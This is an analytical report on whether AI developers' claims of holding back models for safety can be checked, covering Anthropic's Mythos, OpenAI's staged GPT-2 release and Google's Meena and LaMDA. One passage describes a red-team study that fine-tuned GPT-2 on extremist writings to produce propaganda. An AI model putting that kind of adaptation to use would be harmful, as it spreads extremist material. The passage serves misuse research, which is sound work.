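# Claims by AI developers that they held back models for safety, and what could confirm them

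## What a claim of restraint says and why it is hard to check

A claim of restraint is an AI developer's statement that it withheld, delayed or limited access to a model for safety reasons when it could have done otherwise. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic made such a claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document about the model, attributes the decision "not to make it generally available" to the leap in its abilities. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

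These claims bear on how far governments can leave release decisions to the companies. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary from the same month by the law firm CMS, describes release as broadly up to the companies and the European Union's rules as the most comprehensive so far.

A developer can hold back at several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a model learns from a vast body of data. Further training turns it into a usable assistant. Training produces model weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. The next stage is often internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The developer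 may then release the model to everyone at once or in stages. A staged release proceeds by model size or group of users, with time between steps to look for harm. A withheld model is a trained model that its developer keeps wholly or partly from the public.

### Five assertions in one

Anthropic's sentence about Mythos reads like a single fact, but a full claim of restraint bundles five:

1. The model existed and had the stated abilities.
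2. The company could have released it.
3. The company decided not to release it.
4. Safety was the decisive reason, the one without which the company would have acted differently.
5. The wait reduced some risk.

Each of the five assertions in a claim of restraint needs its own evidence. Someone who thinks each one is 90% likely to be true, assuming the ones before it are true, should think there is only about a 59% chance that all five are true.

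The easiest thing to confirm is that the model exists, because outsiders can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos to external testers, including government organizations. The model's abilities are harder to confirm. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) called the published results a "highlight reel" because Anthropic reported 89% agreement between its security contractors and the model on how severe the flaws were, but not how often the model flagged sound code as broken. A model that buried hundreds of real flaws under thousands of false alarms could produce the same highlights. If a company postpones training, there is no model to test. The company is then claiming that it could have built one, and outsiders must judge that claim by its chips, staff and earlier pace.

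Using a model internally is some evidence that a company could have released it, since it proves that the model ran. It does not prove that the company had enough chips to serve millions of customers. An unreleased model looks the same from outside whether a committee voted against its release or nobody ever proposed it. Only a document, log or message made at the time can show which happened.

Checking whether safety was decisive is even harder, because the answer depends on what the company would have done with a harmless model that was just as costly and unfinished. In a footnote to the Mythos system card, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, did not require the decision. This supports the claim of restraint in one respect, since a company bound by a rule would have had little choice. But it also means that outsiders cannot check the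 decision against a test that the company wrote down in advance.

The last assertion, that holding the model back does some good, doesn't depend on the company's motive. A company can hold a model back in good faith and achieve nothing, or do so because it lacks chips and still give defenders useful time. Schneier on Security noted that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of the published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, spoke of such capabilities being broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. If he is right, the benefit of waiting depends on how many flaws people repair before then.

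### Other reasons for the same silence

Suppose that a model existed and did not ship. Fear of harm would explain that, and so would several duller things.

A developer may hold back a model because it is unfinished. Faults that would annoy customers can take months to fix, and a company that needs those months anyway loses nothing by describing the delay as a safety measure. The model may also cost too much to run. Larger models generally need more computing hardware for each answer, so a developer may prefer to wait for better chips and serve only a few dozen organizations in the meantime. A developer worried about hackers might limit access in the same way.

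Fear of legal or reputational damage is closer to a safety motive and easy to mistake for one. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but that reason weakens when liability is doubtful, even if the harm would be grave. One security consultant told WIRED that Anthropic's competitors probably had similar capabilities and were "holding them in reserve" while they watched how regulators treated Anthropic. Governments can also ask a company directly to limit a release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the request of the US government. A company that receives such a request may have its own safety reasons for limiting a release, but it is not entirely free to refuse.

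Publicity is a better explanation for why developers announce that they are holding back a model than for why they actually hold it back. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some analysts dismissed cautious, limited releases as marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for the cynics, noting that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, only two months after presenting Mythos as too dangerous for the public. Researchers divided in much the same way in 2019, when OpenAI withheld a text generator called GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Caution can also please investors. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next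 AI model*.

More than one of these reasons will usually apply, which is why the word "decisive" matters. One way to separate them is to ask what would end the wait. A developer would release an unfinished model when it works, an expensive one when chips get cheaper, and a legally risky one when the law becomes clearer. It should release a dangerous one when safeguards exist or the danger has passed. Fable fits the safety explanation on this test, since Anthropic said it was confident in the new guardrails, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. But companies finish products, buy chips and build safeguards during the same months, so a release date seldom shows which reason was decisive.

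### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when to believe a statement that the listener cannot check. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. In their first version, an able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can ask her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better, and the only payoff that changes is the less able Sally's from that job, which rises from 0 to 2. Sally now wants the firm to think she is able whether or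 not she is, so the firm learns nothing from her answer.

A developer that has held back a model would like customers, regulators and recruits to think it careful, whether it feared misuse by hackers or lacked the chips to run the model. Its claim of restraint therefore usually does little to show which reason was the real one. Farrell and Rabin also describe intermediate cases, in which the speaker has only a limited temptation to exaggerate and talk keeps a rough meaning. For example, a company that expects outside testers to examine its model soon has less room to exaggerate the danger.

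When listeners can't rely on what someone says, they look for a costly signal, which is an action that is evidence of intent because it would be hard for someone without that intent to take. It must also be harder for that person than for someone who has the intent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) restates this condition from Michael Spence's work on hiring, in which education separates able applicants from the rest only if it is so much harder for the less able that they don't try to pass as able. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) starts from the premise that nobody can detect intentions directly, and recommends looking for signals that are hard to send when they are false.

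CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, which sorts costly signals into four kinds. The scheme comes from political scientist Kai Quek's 2020 paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which distinguishes the kinds by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

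Anthropic's actions in 2026 include examples of three kinds. Just Security lists $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and a promise to report within 90 days. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value and also introduce customers to the product. Nolan reports that the company indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from teams that build and run its models. For the remaining kind, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that a state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. A company could do the same.

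| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for a developer | Credibility at zero, low and high cost (Quek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks its word pays | Public promise to report within 90 days | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk | At once | No | Donations to security groups | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment | Later, often in a stream | No | Staff moved off model-building | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
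| Reducible | At once | Yes: a sender who keeps its word recovers the cost | Money in escrow, lost on early release | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

The last column comes from experiments with 1,707 American adults. Quek told them that one country had threatened another with war over territory, varied what the threat had cost the sender, and asked how likely the sender was to follow through, on a scale from 0 to 6. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than a free one. Installment costs had no clear effect by that comparison. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured belief, not honesty, and a threat of war is a long way from a delayed product. Still, the weak showing of installment costs is awkward for AI developers, because a delay costs them mainly in that form, as revenue lost month after month. (*Decoding Intentions* itself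 counts Anthropic's delay of an early Claude as an installment cost.)

Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state with enough to gain from seeming peaceful will accept sunk and installment costs, as a peaceful state would, and then do as it likes. A company has less to gain, but the same reasoning applies. If investors reward a delay by more than the delay costs, a company with no concern for safety would delay too, so the delay would not distinguish it from a careful company.

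### How far a claim should move an outsider

Some arithmetic makes this concrete. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Take an outsider who knows that a company is holding back a model and thinks it 40% likely that safety was decisive. In odds form that is 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if safety was decisive ÷ chance of the evidence if it was not)

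Suppose the company would claim a safety reason with probability 0.9 if safety were the real reason, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, since the claim is flattering either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 3 by 1.5 gives even odds, so the claim raises the probability that safety was the real reason from 40% to only 50%.

Suppose a record turns up, such as a message from the week of the decision in which engineers report that the model is ready and chips are available, but a manager refuses to release the model because of a test result. If a safety reason makes such a record five times as likely as any other reason would, even odds that the reason was safety become 5 to 1, or about 83%. The factor of five must take into account that the company has already made its claim. A memo written later to support the announcement would be nearly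 as likely under either reason, and a factor of 1.2 would raise 50% to only about 55%.

### Restraint that nobody mentions

Outsiders hear of restraint only when someone mentions it, so the claims they can examine are a selected sample. According to Fortune, outsiders first learned of Anthropic's Mythos through a data leak in March 2026, when the company's staff had already been using it for weeks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has called for mandatory disclosure to government of certain severe risks, particularly those from companies' internal use of models, which may otherwise escape public scrutiny.

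A developer that really has held back a model can have good reasons not to say so. Rivals learn from the announcement of a new capability that it is possible and roughly how far behind they are, so a company that fears a race may prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Rabin also describe a game about silence. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She earns 2 if she reveals it before the firm hires her, and 3 if she keeps quiet and the firm hires her as a manager. She prefers silence whichever task is right, so the firm can't infer from her silence which one is worth doing.

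Fear of a race can even reverse the earlier result by keeping careful developers quiet. Suppose developers with a real safety reason claim one only half the time, while the others still claim one with probability 0.6. Hearing the claim then lowers the probability that the company has a real safety reason from 40% to about 36%. If the outsider knows of the withheld model and the company gives no safety reason, the probability instead rises to about 45%. These numbers are invented, like the first set, but they show that the value of a claim depends on how often careful companies keep quiet, which outsiders cannot count.

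A company could stay silent now and prove its case later with a hash commitment. It would publish a short fingerprint of a secret document, which it could later use to show that the document existed when the fingerprint was published and has not changed since. It could also admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's. Both methods work best for models that outsiders know to ask about. For states, Patell and Guest think that ruling out unknown systems might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a country.

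## GPT-2, withheld in public and released in stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research lab, announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model, citing safety concerns. AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time, and the decision started an argument that was still going on in 2025. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, so outsiders can check more of its safety claim than of most such claims.

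GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and reported training it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could produce a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI picked the published samples by hand and estimated that about half the model's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable.

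OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a model about 8% as large, and code for generating text with that smaller model. It described four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing messages.

The February post promised a public discussion of the strategy in six months, but no further releases. In May, OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). By November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the case, described the February release as the first step of that process. OpenAI may have had such a plan from the start, but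 its public statements in February don't show one.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the model released | Published alongside | Mean credibility of its news stories (scale of 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | Not surveyed |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Six-month report, template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
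| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's posts up to May count the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. They are the same models.)

### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's February post on GPT-2 cited "concerns about malicious applications", called its release decision an experiment, and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The post doesn't call the model too dangerous to release, though many people remember OpenAI saying so. IFLScience's *The creators of this fake news generator* attributed that description to the creators. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the popular version an overwrought headline.

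OpenAI's representatives also tried to correct the impression. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, they explained that they had not known the model to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe, and that they worried more about text generators in general than about this one. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model was dangerous, and it is harder to refute. If no harm follows, a company that called its model dangerous looks wrong, while one that was merely unsure can say it has now found out.

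OpenAI is partly to blame for the headlines. It briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they all publish on the same day, and its email mixed news of one model with a general argument about the ethics of publishing. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had.

### What OpenAI learned between releases

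OpenAI gave four research institutions access to its larger models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical tests could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was trained further on a specialized subject. Cornell University and a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied misuse more directly.

Solaiman and colleagues summarize the partners' contract with OpenAI. A partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI therefore had a narrow veto over evidence about its own decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, partly because testers might otherwise fear losing access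 if they share unflattering results.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain had readers judge the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. In an early round, 72% of one group judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might.

For a second survey, in October 2019, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of its three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar unwanted text. The researchers then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. The researchers added the three ratings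 and rescaled the sum to a range of 1 to 10.

The mean score rose by a statistically significant 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million one. It rose by only 0.19 from the 774-million model to the full model, which was not significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The full model's best stories did somewhat better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away, but one objected that a story from the 355-million model had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars.

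OpenAI wrote in November that the small difference in survey results between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a sound argument about the difference between the two models, but the smaller one was public only because OpenAI had released it in August, and the survey did not show that it was harmless. A developer that compares each new model only with the last one it released could reach a very dangerous model through a series of small steps. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI had written that the early credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

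The Middlebury team tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. It collected white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, which means training it further on a small, specialized body of text. The adapted models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and produced propaganda that was mostly consistent with them, although one right-wing model's output briefly called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its theme. The result established that a capable group could misuse GPT-2, but not that any group wanted to or that the generated propaganda would persuade more people than existing propaganda did.

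OpenAI also built detectors for GPT-2's text. The first, from May, distinguished that text from ordinary web pages with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. These figures are for text generated without restricting the model to its most likely words, which is harder to detect than restricted text. The second detector, released in November and built on another language model called RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate for the largest model.

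That was below the 99.9% to 99.99% that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would probably need. Suppose that machines wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and that a detector misclassifies 5% of posts of either kind. It would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine posts, so only about one flag in six would be right. With an error rate of 0.1%, about ten flags in eleven would be right. Detection therefore improved over the nine months, but by OpenAI's own standard the detector still could not work alone.

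Finally, OpenAI looked for actual misuse. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage and which had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, don't plan on public forums, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking them. OpenAI did know that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

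### The replication of August 2019

The case for waiting depended on how long others would need to reproduce the model. One day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated what that would take in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained on 8 graphics processors in a month, so he reasoned that a copy would need about 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected a copy to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the pause. But he noted that a foreign government that wanted to sway an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the small organizations that might help to defend against it could not.

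In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy, putting its weights online for anyone to download. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the training data from links people had shared on Reddit. The computing was worth about $50,000, as Howard had predicted, and Google donated it. Their model was not identical to OpenAI's, because they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data. On most test texts, though, it had a similar perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word.

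In February, OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that it hoped to limit their number at first and gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Such persuasion works only if everyone who replicates the model agrees, so once the Brown version was public, it mattered little who else held back. Withholding the original delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months, rather than nine.

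In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It said it had still gone through with the last stage of its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By its own account, then, OpenAI spent those final months finishing a demonstration and was no longer keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation.

Delaying GPT-2's full release may even have encouraged people to replicate it. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, suspects that fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the lab wrong (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). Nobody can test that suspicion, but it carries some weight because Clark had good reason to view the policy favorably.

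### Critics and defenders

Academic critics argued that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention, according to Howard's summary at the time. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher whose posts Packt Hub collected, thought that withholding the model inflated its reputation and stopped anyone from checking. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its results.

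Howard agreed that GPT-2 contained no algorithmic leap but thought the critics had missed the point. In his view, showing that something is possible is often the hard part, and he had seen laypeople amazed by the model. He was sure people would use it maliciously but could not decide whether OpenAI should publish it.

Cohen objected on more practical grounds. He told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognizing their own output, so withholding them slowed the defenders more than the copiers. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing some 250,000 sample texts for each model size and setting, including the full model, which anyone could use to train a detector without having the weights. OpenAI also found in its own tests that RoBERTa, which does not generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 of equal capacity. But the samples could not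 be used to study the effects of fine-tuning the full model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its early detector fell to 76%.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence faced the same dilemma with Grover, a fake news generator they built to study detection. In May 2019 they too held back the large versions and gave some researchers early access. Their largest model could recognize text from the Grover family with 92% accuracy, and they concluded that releasing large generators helps defend against fake news. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Grover release suggests that a lab could take much the same precautions with less publicity.

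In 2019, Clark defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as a precedent, an argument that did not depend on the model being dangerous. OpenAI hoped eventually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at cognitive work in general. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would then need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. There were none, so OpenAI was making one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model that others could copy so easily, but possibly valuable as a precedent.

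GPT-2's staged release set a lasting precedent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats staged release as an established method. Its other main example is discouraging, because the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in 2026, critics compared the case to GPT-2.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

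GPT-2's existence and the abilities OpenAI described are no longer in dispute. In February 2019, outsiders had to rely on hand-picked samples and the impressions of a few journalists. OpenAI released the full model that November, and anyone can now run it and count how often it fails.

OpenAI could also have released the full model at once. Publishing weights means putting a file online, so a shortage of chips to serve customers can't explain the delay. An unfinished product can't explain it either, since OpenAI had no product planned around GPT-2 that needed repairs, and the paper already reported the full model's results. The February post, which is dated and has seven names on it, recorded the decision to hold back at the time.

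It is less clear that safety was decisive. A wish for publicity would explain the announcement and the embargo, but it explains the following nine months less well, because OpenAI got press coverage on the first day and still went on to negotiate contracts, fund detection work and publish results that made it look bad. None of this required much of OpenAI, so it is only moderate evidence that safety was the main reason.

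The more serious rival explanation is practice, since a lab preparing for dangerous models has a reason to withhold a harmless one. That is still a kind of safety motive, but it is little evidence that the withheld model itself is dangerous. OpenAI gave both reasons in 2019, saying that it feared misuse and wanted to develop norms for publication. In May it listed factors behind its release of the 355-million-parameter model, including ease of use, the likelihood of replication and the demand for good uses, but it did not say which of them would have changed its decision.

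Later accounts have made this harder to settle. In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the apparent power of the systems of the day. OpenAI said it had then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and that all it could do was practice for that moment. Miles Brundage, who had signed the February post and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that no part of the decision rested on that belief and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

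OpenAI had a stake in defending its policy of releasing models and learning from their use, and Brundage had a stake in defending his own work. The 2019 documents partly support both. Clark's remark about historical examples shows that people were thinking about practicing for AGI, but the February post gives misuse as the reason for withholding the model and does not mention a sudden jump.

### Why the absence of misuse settles so little

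When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Five years later, OpenAI (2024) told the US government that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the weights.

That result has at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been dangerous, and the slow release kept it from people who would have misused it before anyone was ready. It may never have been very dangerous, because writing spam by hand was already cheap and the model's output needed too much editing. Or people may have misused it where OpenAI wasn't looking.

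Timing is a large part of the difficulty. Until August, almost nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could use a full-size model, so the absence of harm from one was not evidence of how dangerous it was. OpenAI could learn only from the smaller models, which it had released because it thought them less risky. Nor could anyone compare the forums with how they would have looked if OpenAI had published everything in February.

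Weak monitoring makes it even harder to tell whether the model was harmless or the staged release contained a dangerous one. Suppose an observer considers the two explanations equally likely, and OpenAI's monitoring of forums would find nothing 90% of the time if the model was harmless and 80% of the time if it was dangerous but contained. Finding nothing would then raise the probability that the model was harmless from 50% to about 53%. These figures are invented, but any two similar percentages would also give a small shift.

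Events after November 2019 are more informative, because the full model was by then available to everyone. If the delay alone had been preventing a surge in fake news, the surge should have followed. Clark judged in 2024 that all the misuses on OpenAI's list eventually occurred, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less effect than he had expected. He also thought that OpenAI had run too few experiments to justify its list. It had tested synthetic news, for example, but not impersonation. Clark's assessment suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

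A defender of the staged release can still answer that nine months of warnings had made readers and websites more careful, as OpenAI had hoped. The state of the detectors in November makes that answer rather weak, but nobody measured how wary the public was before and after the warnings. OpenAI also could not watch what people did with the weights after release, because they could run the model without its servers. It kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access through its own servers, partly for the revenue and partly to respond to misuse. This let it see much more of how people used the model, and its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that the misuse it found often took different forms from those it had feared most.

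## Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA before ChatGPT

Google held back its chatbots with far less publicity than OpenAI gave GPT-2. On January 28, 2020, Google researchers announced Meena, a chatbot meant to talk about anything. Near the end of the announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that safety and bias were a key focus and that, given those challenges, Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo". They added that Google might release the model's weights in the coming months, but it never did.

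In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, a much larger successor to Meena. Google published a technical paper on it in January 2022 and let some outsiders try restricted versions later that year. Most people first heard of LaMDA in June 2022, when a Google engineer said it was sentient. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Neither Google nor Anthropic, which says it was holding back its own chatbot, had a comparable product on the market then. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

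### What Google measured

Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested it by having crowd workers chat with it about whatever they liked. Workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Including specificity penalizes bland replies. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sensibleness but 0% for specificity, for an SSA of 35%.

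Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested. Its large lead over other chatbots is weak evidence of whether it was fit for the public. Five of the 79 points came from a rule that deleted repetitive replies. Before Google added the rule, about a third of conversations became repetitive toward the end. In one of them, a user who had mentioned being depressed asked for a joke, and Meena kept returning to the same pun about a scarecrow long after the user had asked it to stop.

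The Meena paper contains no safety score. A separate filter removed potentially sensitive or toxic replies before anyone judged them, and the testers had no incentive to provoke the chatbot. The 79% score therefore neither supports nor undermines the reason Google gave for keeping Meena private.

LaMDA's largest version had 137 billion parameters, and this time Google measured safety. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to talk to the model naturally, raise sensitive topics, and try to make it break safety rules covering, for example, harmful suggestions and unfair bias. A reply counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of three raters saw no violation. The researchers also measured groundedness, the share of replies making claims about the outside world that known sources could support.

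| Measure | Largest model before fine-tuning | Finished LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safety | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Groundedness | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The improvement came from extra training on human ratings. The finished system wrote several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted raters would call unsafe, and picked the best of the rest. It had also learned to look up facts with a search tool. Increasing the model's size did little for safety on its own. Without the extra training, the safety score rose only from 84.8% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 88% for the largest.

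A safety score of 95.2% means that about 70 of the 1,458 test replies failed. The researchers took the test from conversations meant to provoke the model, so ordinary users would have seen failures less often, but a company with billions of users would still have had many. The groundedness score was the bigger problem for a search company, because more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had no support in known sources. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly explained that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then said he had brought back moon rocks.

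Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA still performed far below crowd workers on safety and groundedness, and that most testers found common problems but missed rare ones. They called it "not the final version" and a step toward versions ready for production. Because they wrote this at the time, it is good evidence that LaMDA was unfinished in January 2022. Being unfinished is usually an alternative to safety as an explanation for holding a product back, but the two are hard to separate here because the false and offensive replies that made LaMDA unfinished also made it unsafe. Neither paper gives a score at which Google would have considered its chatbot ready.

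### The restricted trials

Google presented an app called AI Test Kitchen at its developer conference in May 2022. Access was by invitation, and Google's chief executive, Pichai, expected some offensive text to slip through, according to Quartz. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* reported that only Google's staff had used LaMDA before the app opened to outsiders.

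Google gave outsiders demos of specific tasks rather than open conversation with LaMDA. In one demo, users named a place and LaMDA described it; in another, they stated a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. Google added safety filters and techniques to keep the model on topic. In *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, Google called outside feedback "the next, most helpful step" and asked users to mark replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

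The trials let outsiders confirm that LaMDA existed and worked, but not test how it would behave in unrestricted conversation, which was the basis of Google's case for caution. Deborah Raji, an AI auditing researcher, objected that Google's control over the prompts left outsiders with "a skewed understanding" of the system.

The trials also show that Google was slowly moving toward a release at least six months before ChatGPT came out.

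### Safety, reputation and search revenue

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether ChatGPT was "a missed opportunity" for Google, which had had LaMDA for a while. CNBC obtained an account of the meeting, which Newsio (2022) reposted. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust Google's answers. Gizmodo described their concern as a risk to the company's reputation. According to 9to5Google (2022), Dean first acknowledged that chatbots met a real need, then discussed their problems.

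Google had given a slightly different reason in 2020, concern about safety and fairness. That is concern for the people who use a chatbot or whom it talks about, whereas a damaged reputation hurts Google. A single false medical answer can do both kinds of harm, so both reasons often support the same decision. They would not apply equally to a start-up with the same model, though. Its wrong answers would harm each person who trusted them just as much as Google's would, but the start-up would have less of a reputation to lose.

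Pichai and Dean made roughly that comparison, which suggests that reputation mattered a lot to them. But concern for public safety alone could have led them to say much the same. ChatGPT had just passed one million users while Google's search engine had billions, so the same error rate would expose far more people to errors at Google, and those people would be more likely to believe what they read.

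Outsiders pointed to a third interest, protecting Google's search advertising. Google earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, described the fear that such models would reduce Google's market share and weaken its role as people's "entry point" to the internet, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*.

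A desire to protect search would explain why Google waited while it had no serious rival and hurried once it had one, but the evidence for this motive is only circumstantial. Nowak was describing what investors feared from language models, and did not accuse Google of holding LaMDA back to protect search. Google also published detailed accounts of how it had built Meena and LaMDA, which would be odd for a company that wanted to keep chatbots off the market.

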